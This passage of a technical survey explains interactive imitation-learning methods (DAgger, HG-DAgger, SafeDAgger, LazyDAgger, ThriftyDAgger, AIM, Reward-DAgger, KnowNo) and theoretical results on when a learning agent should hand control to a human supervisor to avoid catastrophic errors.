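Under certain conditions, this removes the quadratic growth in cost that plain behaviour cloning can suffer. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average error, over the states visited in all $N$ rounds, of the best single policy an engineer could have picked with hindsight. With unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

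$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

As before, $T$ is the length of the task and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. The last term does not grow with $T$. If a mistake spoils the rest of the task, $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger needs an expert's answer for every state it collects. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, collected up to 390,000 states per round when they ran it in a racing simulator. At the simulator's 30 decisions a second, that is about 3.6 hours of driving. Their expert was a program, but a person would tire long before labeling that many states.

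### A human who watches and takes over

People also give worse answers when they are not in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues) explains that drivers rely on feeling the car respond. In the simplest form of DAgger, the car doesn't respond to the driver's commands, so the driver cannot tell whether a correction was too large. If the expert controls a random share of the steps, the car responds to only some commands, which feels like a lag in the steering. Drivers may then overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when an aircraft's control system interferes with their inputs, and the agent learns the overcorrections.

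HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) instead gives the human driver uninterrupted control during each takeover. The agent drives until the human judges that it has entered a dangerous state. The human then takes over by turning the steering wheel, brings the car back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the steps under human control go into the training data, so the agent learns from complete recoveries by a driver who could feel how the car responded.

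Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the agent had to weave between cars parked about every 30 metres. Every method started from the same clone, trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and then trained for five more rounds, with up to 2,000 more actions in each round. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the agent controlled more of the steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had begun to make the driver's answers worse.

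Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In the final tests, the plain clone had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's had no collisions and stayed on the road. But the clone and DAgger's policy each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues treat the road results as a reason for further testing.

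The driver's interventions can also help set an automatic trigger for handing over control. HG-DAgger's policy is an ensemble, and the computer records how much its members disagree each time the driver takes over. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these measurements. In simulation, the trained agent had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold and about 7.5 when it started in states above it.

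The main drawback of human gating is that someone has to watch all the time, including the long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Kelly and colleagues add that the method suits only tasks in which a person can spot danger and react quickly.

### SafeDAgger: predicting a deviation from the expert

A robot-gated agent has to judge whether it needs the expert without first seeing the expert's answer. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho introduced in the same 2016 paper, trains a second network to make that judgement. The second network reads features from inside the driving network and predicts whether the agent's steering is too far from what the expert would choose:

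$$\lVert \pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\rVert^2>\tau$$

In Zhang and Cho's method, the expert drives when a safety classifier predicts that the squared difference between the agent's action and the expert's will exceed a limit, $\tau$. Otherwise the agent drives. Zhang and Cho set $\tau$ at 0.0025, which classed about a fifth of the initial training examples as unsafe. This limit corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

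Predicting whether the agent's steering is wrong may be easier than steering correctly. The second network could learn, for example, that the agent steers adequately on an empty road but poorly in traffic. In the images Zhang and Cho inspected, it seemed to rely on other cars and the start of a sharp bend as signs of danger.

The agent trained on seven simulated tracks and was tested on three others. Even the initial clone completed all its laps without damage when the expert took over on request. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. Training on the states where the agent had asked for help then reduced its need for help, and after three rounds it drove perfectly by itself. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples.

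The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and, unlike a person, could take over for a thirtieth of a second. Zhang and Cho partly addressed this difference with an extra run in which the network predicted deviations one second ahead, and they saw a similar trend. But SafeDAgger still uses the same threshold to take and return control, so control can pass back and forth many times when the prediction hovers around that threshold.

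### LazyDAgger: fewer and longer handovers

Each change of control between agent and supervisor is a *context switch*. The supervisor has to leave other work, reach the controls and understand the scene before acting. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of switches by using two thresholds, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 to avoid switching constantly around 19.

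Like SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger hands control to the supervisor when it predicts a deviation above a threshold $\beta_H$. It takes control back only when the deviation falls below a stricter threshold, $\beta_R<\beta_H$. While the supervisor is acting, LazyDAgger doesn't need to predict the deviation, because it can compare the supervisor's action with the one the agent would have taken. During training, it adds noise to the supervisor's commands, as DART does.

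On three simulated walking and running tasks with a program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger, and its policies did at least as well. Hoque and colleagues also tested both rules on a real robot with a human supervisor. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle, with no further training during the test. The clone alone never succeeded in ten trials. The robot succeeded twice with SafeDAgger's rule and eight times with LazyDAgger's.

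Most of the difference came from interventions that ended too soon. SafeDAgger's rule often returned control before the supervisor had got the cloth past the difficult stage, and five of its ten trials reached the limit of 15 actions. In the remaining failures, three with SafeDAgger and two with LazyDAgger, the robot needed help but did not ask for it, a problem that better rules for ending interventions cannot fix.

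### Working out the supervisor's burden

Longer handovers mean more work for the supervisor in each one, so fewer switches do not always save time. Hoque and colleagues measured the burden as the time spent switching plus the time spent acting. In a follow-up paper, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, wrote this as

$$B=C(L+I)$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions and $I$ the number of supervisor actions in each. $L$ is the delay from switching to the supervisor and back, measured in the number of actions that would fit into that time.

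Suppose one rule calls the supervisor 20 times for 2 actions each, and another calls 4 times for 20 actions each. The burdens are

$$20(L+2)=20L+40\qquad\text{and}\qquad 4(L+20)=4L+80$$

The second rule needs twice as many actions but 16 fewer interventions. The two rules take the same total time when $16L=40$, or $L=2.5$, and above that the rule with longer interventions takes less. If an action takes two seconds, the break-even delay is five seconds, which is less than most people need to put down other work and walk over to a robot.

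In the cloth trials, LazyDAgger made 21 switches and needed 43 supervisor actions, while SafeDAgger made 53 switches and needed 34 actions. With 32 fewer switches and 9 more actions, LazyDAgger placed less total burden on the supervisor if $L$ exceeded about 0.6. In the three simulated tasks, the break-even values of $L$ were 0, 8.6 and 15.2 actions. (The LazyDAgger paper gives half these figures because it counts each direction separately.) Even 15 actions is a short delay for a walking robot that acts many times a second, so the longer handovers should usually suit a human supervisor. This advantage disappears if the supervisor is a program that takes over instantly.

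The formula counts every action and every second of delay equally. It leaves out how tiring the interruptions are and how long the human spends watching, which is most of the work in a human-gated system.

### ThriftyDAgger: asking when a state is new or risky

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger both base the handover on whether the agent would act differently from the expert, but the size of that difference is a poor guide to danger. A gripper moving through empty space can take a very different route from the expert's and do no harm, while a small difference matters a great deal when a robot is bringing a fork to someone's mouth. Novelty isn't a sufficient test either, because the fork may be in a familiar place and still need precise handling.

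ThriftyDAgger therefore asks for help if a state is new or if the agent is likely to fail from it. It measures novelty by the disagreement of an ensemble. For risk, it trains a network $Q$ to estimate the chance that the agent will reach its goal from state $s$ after action $a$, with a discount for delay. $Q$ learns from transitions between states. If the next state is not a goal, training pulls the current estimate towards a slightly reduced version of the next one, so information about success spreads backwards from the goal. The risk is then

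$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q(s,a)$$

The risk estimate is more trustworthy in states that pass the novelty test, because they resemble the data that $Q$ learned from. In a new state, the agent asks for help regardless of the risk estimate.

The supervisor chooses a target *query rate* $\alpha$, the share of steps on which the agent should ask. ThriftyDAgger then sets each of the two starting thresholds automatically, so that a share $\alpha$ of the states the agent has already visited score above it. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 10,000 past states, each threshold falls just below the 100 highest scores. The agent regains control only when its action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below its median over past states.

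The budget is a target, and the actual handover rate can exceed it. Each of the two tests uses the whole budget, so if they pick out different states, the total can reach twice the target even when future states resemble past ones. In the main experiment, with a target of 1%, novelty triggered a handover on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%.

In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, with a human supervisor at a keyboard. Every method started with 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps. The table shows averages per successful training episode and the results of tests after training.

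| Method | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 | 18 |
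| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best agent, and removing either test made the agent clearly worse. But ThriftyDAgger used about twice as many human actions per episode as HG-DAgger, so some of its advantage may come from extra data rather than better timing. By the burden formula, its training episodes burden the supervisor less than SafeDAgger's only if $L$ is above about 8 actions, and less than LazyDAgger's only if $L$ is above about 52.

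In the last column, where the trained agents could ask for help, LazyDAgger succeeded less often than SafeDAgger, although it had done much better with the cloth. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the result suggests that an agent that hands over control less often can miss some handovers it needs.

Hoque and colleagues then had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. The clone failed all 15 trials. Without help, HG-DAgger's agent succeeded 10 times and ThriftyDAgger's 12 times. With help, both succeeded every time. The two methods needed similar amounts of human action on this task, but ThriftyDAgger did not need anyone to watch for trouble.

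### Learning when a person would step in

A trigger based on an ensemble's disagreement can miss dangers and raise false alarms. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show an example of each in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly swerved right, the expert wanted to intervene but the trigger did not fire. Later in training, the trigger sent a request for help on a bend that the agent could take safely.

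Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, or AIM, instead trains a score $Q$ to predict whether a person would step in. The expert's own action $a_h$ should score −1. The agent's action $a_r$ should score +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a limit $\epsilon$. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(s,a_h)+1)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[f\cdot(Q(s,a_r)-1)^2\bigr]$$

where $f$ is 1 if $\lVert a_r-a_h\rVert^2>\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. As the agent comes to act like the expert, fewer of its actions get the +1 label and its scores fall. A second part of the training passes scores back to earlier states, so that the agent can ask before it makes the mistake. Without this part, the trained agent's success rate in the driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

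The agent asks for help when its action scores above a threshold, which AIM sets at the top 5% of scores on states the agent has visited. Because the threshold falls with the scores, lower scores alone don't guarantee fewer requests. In the tests, though, the agent asked less often in places it had mastered.

A person needs to watch only the first two runs, which supply the initial examples. After that, AIM decides when to ask. Cai and colleagues gave each method a budget of 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, counting every step the expert watched for human-gated methods but only the steps on which the expert acted for robot-gated ones.

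With this budget, AIM's agent completed 82% of routes in the driving simulator, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger's agent completed 58%, Ensemble-DAgger's 60% and HG-DAgger's 61%. In a four-room grid world, AIM's agent reached the goal 63% of the time after about 400 steps of expert action, while ThriftyDAgger's reached it 42% of the time after 2,000.

These are large gains, but neural networks stood in for the human in every experiment. These networks step in whenever the agent's action differs from their own by more than $\epsilon$, which is the rule that AIM's score is trained to predict. Real supervisors get distracted, react late and disagree with one another. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a correct expert and ran no study with people.

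### Reward-DAgger: watching progress on the task

Most of these rules depend on the policy they monitor. When the agent retrains, its errors and its ensemble's disagreement change, so the trigger has to change too. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by monitoring the robot's progress on the task instead. A general model, Robometer-4B, estimates that progress from 0 to 1 using the camera images and a written instruction. Because it doesn't use the policy's internal features or planned actions, the same trigger can serve different policies.

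Reward-DAgger asks for help in two situations. One is a sudden loss of progress, for example when the robot drops an object. The other is a long stretch without progress, for example when it keeps missing a grasp. To detect both, the computer calculates the *rank correlation* $\rho$ between time and estimated progress over a window of recent steps. It is +1 if progress rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if there is no trend. The robot asks for help when

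$$(\rho_{75}<-0.9\ \text{ and }\ \Delta\ge 0.05)\quad\text{or}\quad \rho_{225}<0$$

where the subscript is the number of steps in the window and $\Delta$ is the drop from the highest estimate in the shorter window. The condition on $\Delta$ prevents a steady but tiny decline from triggering a request.

With the best setting for each of four simulated tasks, Li and colleagues' detector reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96%, higher than any of the five detectors they compared it with. Settings chosen on a single task did not transfer reliably to others. Settings chosen on three tasks together kept their average accuracy on a fourth, but the alarms came about 7% later.

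Li and colleagues then used one fixed setting for all their training experiments, including four tasks on a real robot arm with human supervisors. The table gives the agent's success rates, in per cent, when working alone before training and after two rounds of corrections. Diff-DAgger, one of the alternatives, asks for help when a diffusion policy's training error is high for the action it proposes.

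| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| Empty a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

On average, Reward-DAgger raised success from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for Diff-DAgger. Each figure in the table comes from 20 runs, so a single run can change it by 5 points, and the average is better evidence than any one row. In 9 of 12 comparisons, Reward-DAgger also had the highest return on human effort (task performance gained per unit of supervisor work).

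Reward-DAgger's main weakness is that it reacts only after a failure has begun to show, and its test for stalled progress needs 225 steps of evidence. The supervisor can still redo a missed grasp at that point, but it is too late to save a dropped glass. Li and colleagues say that the method has limited use where the risks are high or failures are hard to undo, and they suggest adding a model that predicts failures.

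### Asking which option to take

A robot that plans with a language model may need a person only to answer a question, not to take the controls. If it is told to "bring me the cup" in a room with two cups, it can fetch either one, but the instruction doesn't specify which. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a rule for such cases. The language model proposes several next steps and assigns a confidence to each. Conformal calibration, the method that sets alarm thresholds from past runs, is then used to set a confidence cut-off from examples with known answers, so that the right option passes in a chosen share of cases. If exactly one option passes, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the person which to choose.

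Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the red cup 0.48, the blue cup 0.44 and everything else less than 0.1, two options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the red cup" and the model gave it 0.93, the robot would fetch it without asking. A stricter target lowers the cut-off, so more options are above it and the robot asks more often.

The rule responds to ambiguity, which a novelty detector would miss in a familiar kitchen. But if either cup would do, two options may remain, and the robot will ask about a choice that doesn't matter. The rule also offers little protection if the model didn't propose the right option.

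### After the handover

The supervisor cannot take over immediately when the agent asks. Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while it waits, which is reasonable for an arm folding cloth. A car in traffic has to keep driving safely until someone responds, so a robot-gated system often needs one of the other fallbacks while it waits.

In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to return control to the agent, and has to guess whether it will manage from there. LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and AIM return control when the agent's proposed action is close to the supervisor's. The supervisor then doesn't have to guess, but agreement on one action is weak evidence that the agent can handle the next ten actions. ThriftyDAgger addresses this with an extra condition on risk, based on the agent's chances of finishing the task.

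In the Reward-DAgger experiments, the supervisor kept control until the end of the episode. This way, control can't return to the robot too early and each episode has at most one interruption, but the supervisor may do a lot of work the robot could have done. If a problem came up in the first minute of an hour-long task, the supervisor would control the robot for the other 59.

Most of these methods train the policy only on the supervisor's actions, since training on the agent's own would teach it to repeat its mistakes. The agent's actions are still useful for training the trigger. ThriftyDAgger uses them to estimate risk, and AIM uses them to spread its scores to states where nobody intervened.

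The timing of requests also determines what the agent learns. Cai and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch on only the expert actions that AIM had requested. This agent did about as well as one trained on corrections from an expert who watched throughout. But corrections come mostly from moments when something has gone wrong, so they include few examples of ordinary work. In their simulated tests, Li and colleagues therefore drew 30% of the training examples from the original demonstrations and 70% from the corrections.

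## What can be proved about asking for help

Experiments support most of the handover rules described so far, but they can't show what an agent will do in situations nobody tested. Several theorems address the more general question of whether an agent can ask for help less and less often and still do hardly more harm than its supervisor would. The answer depends on what the agent can assume, either about how the supervisor chooses actions or about how much nearby situations have in common.

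The guarantee that Ross and colleagues proved for DAgger does not settle this, because it assumes that the agent can start afresh after every training run. An agent that cannot replace its car after a crash needs a guarantee that covers its whole life, including the early part when it has learned almost nothing.

### Acting only as far as the likely models agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitation agent for a world that never resets. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can reset a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything a client might need.

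The agent starts with a list of possible models of its supervisor. Each model gives a probability for every action, based on everything that has happened so far, and has a starting weight that reflects how plausible it is. Whenever the supervisor acts, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the models that gave that action a high probability. The agent's own actions don't change the weights, since they reveal nothing about the supervisor.

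At each step, the agent ranks its models by weight and considers only the most likely ones. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The second model stays because 0.3 is a third of 0.9. The third drops out because 0.06 is only about 6% of 0.96, and the fourth drops out too.

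The agent then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the supervisor. If $\pi_k(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under model $k$, the chance of asking is

$$\theta = 1-\sum_a \min_k \pi_k(a)$$

Suppose one model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while the other gives each 0.5. The lowest values are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, so the agent goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30%, and asks the remaining 20%. If both models gave left and right 0.5 each, the lowest values would add up to 1 and the agent would never ask. The agent therefore asks only when its models disagree about how the supervisor chooses, however much the supervisor's choices vary.

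This works only if the supervisor acts on the same history that the agent sees. In the earlier example, where the expert knows which of two doors is unlocked, every model might converge to 50% for each door, and the agent would then guess without asking.

If the supervisor's true policy is among the models the agent keeps, taking the lowest probability ensures that the agent never chooses an action by itself more often than the supervisor would, so it never chooses one that the supervisor would always avoid. Averaging the models would not ensure this. In the left-right example, the average probability of going right is 0.4, which is too high if the first model is the true one.

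Asking raises these probabilities slightly, because the supervisor may also go right. If the first model is true, the total chance of going right is $0.3+0.2\times0.3=0.36$, compared with 0.3 for the supervisor acting alone. In general, the total is at most $1+\theta$ times the supervisor's own probability. These factors multiply over a long run, so the agent stays close to the supervisor only if $\theta$ shrinks.

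### How fast requests fade, and what stays unlikely

Cohen and colleagues prove that it does shrink. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions and $w$ the starting weight of the supervisor's true policy. Their limited-querying theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\;\le\; s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum runs over the agent's whole life, so it can be finite only if the chance of asking tends to zero. The agent may still keep asking forever, but less and less often. If the chance of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, for example, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, and the agent would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in its first million.

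The safety theorem compares the agent with a supervisor who acts the whole time. Let $p$ be the chance that some bad event happens within $t$ steps under the supervisor. The chance that it happens under the agent, while the true policy stays among the models the agent keeps, is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

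As $p$ approaches zero, the denominator grows without limit, so the bound approaches zero. Events that are unlikely enough under the supervisor therefore stay unlikely under the agent. The true policy stays among the kept models throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. A smaller $\alpha$ thus makes the agent safer, but the agent then keeps more models and asks for help more often.

The theorem holds however bad the event is, whereas most earlier theory assumes a maximum loss. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters because people work hardest to prevent the worst events. A rise from 1% to 2% in the chance of an event should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. But the theorem requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A client who dislikes automated emails and can spot them breaks this condition.

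The bound falls extremely slowly as $p$ shrinks. In an easy case with two actions, a true policy that starts with half the weight, $\alpha=0.05$ and a single step, $s$ is 960,000 and the bound drops below 1 only if $p$ is below about $10^{-43}$. For one step, the factor $1+\theta$ gives a much tighter limit of $2p$, but that limit doubles with every further step. The theorem shows that the supervisor's safety carries over in principle, but it is useless for calculating a real machine's risk.

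Cohen and colleagues also ran the agent on a toy problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, and each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The supervisor says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. The agent has twelve such probabilities to learn, so there are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ possible models. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

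Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked the supervisor about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. On most steps no client wanted a recommendation. Clients made roughly 12,300 requests per run, and the agent referred about 4% of them. With equal starting weights, the limited-querying theorem's bound on the sum is about $2\times10^{50}$ in this problem, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in 32,768 steps.

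The supervisor's true policy was on this agent's list, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues concede that a real agent often can't meet this requirement, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They think a close approximation might be enough but don't prove it. An engineer must also choose $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. Because $\alpha$ has to shrink along with $w$, the bound on requests grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, so halving the true policy's starting weight makes the bound 16 times larger.

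A training period in which the supervisor takes every action can raise that weight first. If half the remaining models confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true policy's weight nearly doubles each time, and about 20 steps could raise it from one in a million to a large share. Training helps much less if each wrong model differs from the true policy at only one step, because each step then rules out only one of them.

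*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach to an agent that pursues reward as well as safety. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimising risky. Its average reward approaches that of the best mentor available, and its own optimising policy does not trigger any given event with a simple description before a mentor has. The design relies on a prior over all computable worlds, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

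### Why few questions can mean near-certain catastrophe

An agent in a complex setting can't keep a weight for every plausible supervisor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) rely on similarity between situations instead. At each of $T$ steps, their agent receives an input $x_t$, which is a list of $n$ numbers describing its situation, and either acts or asks. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$ in situation $x$, where a catastrophe is any irreversible error. The chance of getting through the whole run is

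$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

This is a demanding standard, because small risks add up over a long run. Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step fall to zero. A risk of $1/\sqrt T$ per step meets that requirement, but the chance of surviving all $T$ steps also falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total gap between the supervisor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe to approach zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes these chances, because it can't tell from a near miss how likely the disaster was. It learns only from the supervisor's answers.

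Their first theorem shows that for any rule under which an agent's requests for help grow more slowly than $T$, there are problems in which the supervisor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does once $T$ is large enough. This holds even if the agent knows every future input in advance.

The proof uses a single input between 0 and 1 and two actions. Plaut and colleagues divide this range into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe. The other is safe at the edges, but its risk rises to $1/(2f)$ in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is the safe one, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. In a section where it has never asked, the agent can only guess, and it is wrong half the time.

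Suppose the agent takes a million steps, divided into about 31,600 sections, and asks for help 1,000 times. It can ask in at most about 3% of the sections. In the rest, it makes about 484,000 wrong choices, with an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 126,000 per choice. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about $e^{-3.8}$, or 2%. With 100 million steps, 10,000 requests and a million sections, the chance is about 4 in a million. The supervisor has a 100% chance of avoiding catastrophe in both cases.

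The number of sections must be between the number of requests and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask once in each and then know everything. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least 61% of the time. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that asks at a constant rate, because its requests grow in proportion to $T$, but such an agent never becomes independent.

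The theorem describes an unusual worst case, in which the supervisor's policy has to become more intricate as the run gets longer, switching between actions across ever narrower sections. Real supervisors probably follow simpler rules, and the second half of the paper shows that simpler rules are enough to avoid the worst case.

### Asking when an input is far from earlier answers

The positive result needs two main assumptions. One is *local generalisation*: if the supervisor approved an action in one situation, that action is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the supervisor's action in situation $x$, then for some constant $L$ and every pair of situations $x$ and $x'$,

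$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Whether this assumption holds depends on how the situation is represented in numbers. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone would break the assumption, but a description that placed them far apart could still satisfy it. Without some such assumption, any departure from what the supervisor would do could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake.

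The sections in the impossibility proof satisfy local generalisation, so the agent also needs a limit on how intricate the supervisor's policy can be. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, a class might contain every rule for braking when a reading is above some cut-off. These rules can assign either action to a single reading, but given two different readings, none of them requires braking only at the lower one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

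A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is a stricter condition, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner.

The algorithm has two parts. The first, called Hedge, keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. It picks a policy at random, favoring those with higher weights, and proposes that policy's action. At random moments, the agent asks the supervisor for an action and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen a different one.

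The second part checks each proposal before the agent acts. It measures the distance from the current input to the nearest earlier input where the supervisor, asked during such a check, chose the proposed action. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor has said "brake" at 0.30 and "accelerate" at 0.80, and the threshold is 0.05. At 0.34, the agent can carry out a proposal to brake, since the nearest "brake" is 0.04 away. If the proposal is to accelerate, the agent asks, because the nearest "accelerate" is 0.46 away, even though the supervisor has answered "brake" nearby.

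Each part covers a weakness of the other. Hedge limits how often the agent's action differs from the supervisor's, but by itself it would allow a few fatal errors. The distance check limits the cost of each error, since an action that the supervisor approved nearby adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance. Write the threshold as $\varepsilon^{1/n}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T\varepsilon$ errors that each cost at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$, so the total extra risk is about

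$$L\,T\,\varepsilon^{1+1/n}$$

With $\varepsilon=T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$, this equals $L\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, which approaches zero as the run gets longer. The number of requests grows as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero, but very slowly when the number of dimensions $n$ is large. The exponent is 5/6 for one dimension and 41/42 for ten. The agent needs supporting answers close to every place it may visit, and the number of places multiplies with each dimension. If ten evenly spaced points cover a line, the same spacing requires 100 points in a square and 10 billion in ten dimensions.

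The first part of the algorithm is also too slow for large problems. With one-dimensional inputs, a million steps and a VC dimension of 5, the guaranteed size of the finite set is about $10^{28}$ policies. Plaut and colleagues present the work as theory and report no experiments.

### When actions change what happens next

In that model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and the theorem compares it with the supervisor on the same sequence of inputs. A robot also has work to do, and its actions determine which situations it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this setting.

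Plaut and colleagues explain the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent can't know which is which until it has tried one, and then it can't go back. Some earlier theory avoids the problem by comparing the agent with the best it could still do from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as successful. Cohen, Catt and Hutter used a lenient standard of this kind for exploring agents. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a supervisor that starts from the same state and runs separately. If the supervisor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent falls further behind at every later step.

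Their proof turns the previous result into a general method. It starts with any learning algorithm that makes few mistakes when someone corrects it after every step. If the agent instead asks for corrections at random, on average $k$ times in $T$ steps, the bound on its mistakes rises by a factor of at most $T/k$. Adding the distance check then limits the harm from these mistakes enough to avoid catastrophe.

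The last step needs no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's shortfall in reward into two parts, one from choosing worse actions than the supervisor would in the same states and the other from reaching worse states. The distance check limits the first part. To limit the second, they extend local generalisation to what happens next, assuming that if the agent follows advice from a nearby state, the probabilities of its next states are close to those under the supervisor's own action. The agent's states then stay close, on average, to those the supervisor would have reached. The total shortfall is at most $T+1$ times the extra risk in the catastrophe problem, and that risk shrinks fast enough for the average shortfall per step to approach zero.

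The new recipe also needs fewer requests. The table shows how many steps it takes under each bound for requests to fall to one in ten steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Exponent, 2024 | Steps needed | Exponent, 2025 | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | $10^6$ | 3/4 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 9/10 | $10^{10}$ | 5/6 | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 41/42 | $10^{42}$ | 21/22 | $10^{22}$ |

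In exchange for the saving, the bound on extra catastrophe risk falls slightly more slowly than before, as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ instead of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. Even the better bound is of no practical use in ten dimensions, because a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would need about six trillion years to take $10^{22}$ steps.

These are upper limits for an agent that starts with no data, and an actual agent might ask far less. Plaut and colleagues expect that recordings made in advance would help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with requests. An imitation agent has such recordings, but the theorem doesn't yet cover that case.

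The agent must also be able to measure distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. Real detectors are far from perfect. An agent using the distance scores from Agia's box-closing tests would ask for help with every unusual box, even those it could close alone. If an agent's score missed real differences between states, the guarantee would no longer hold.

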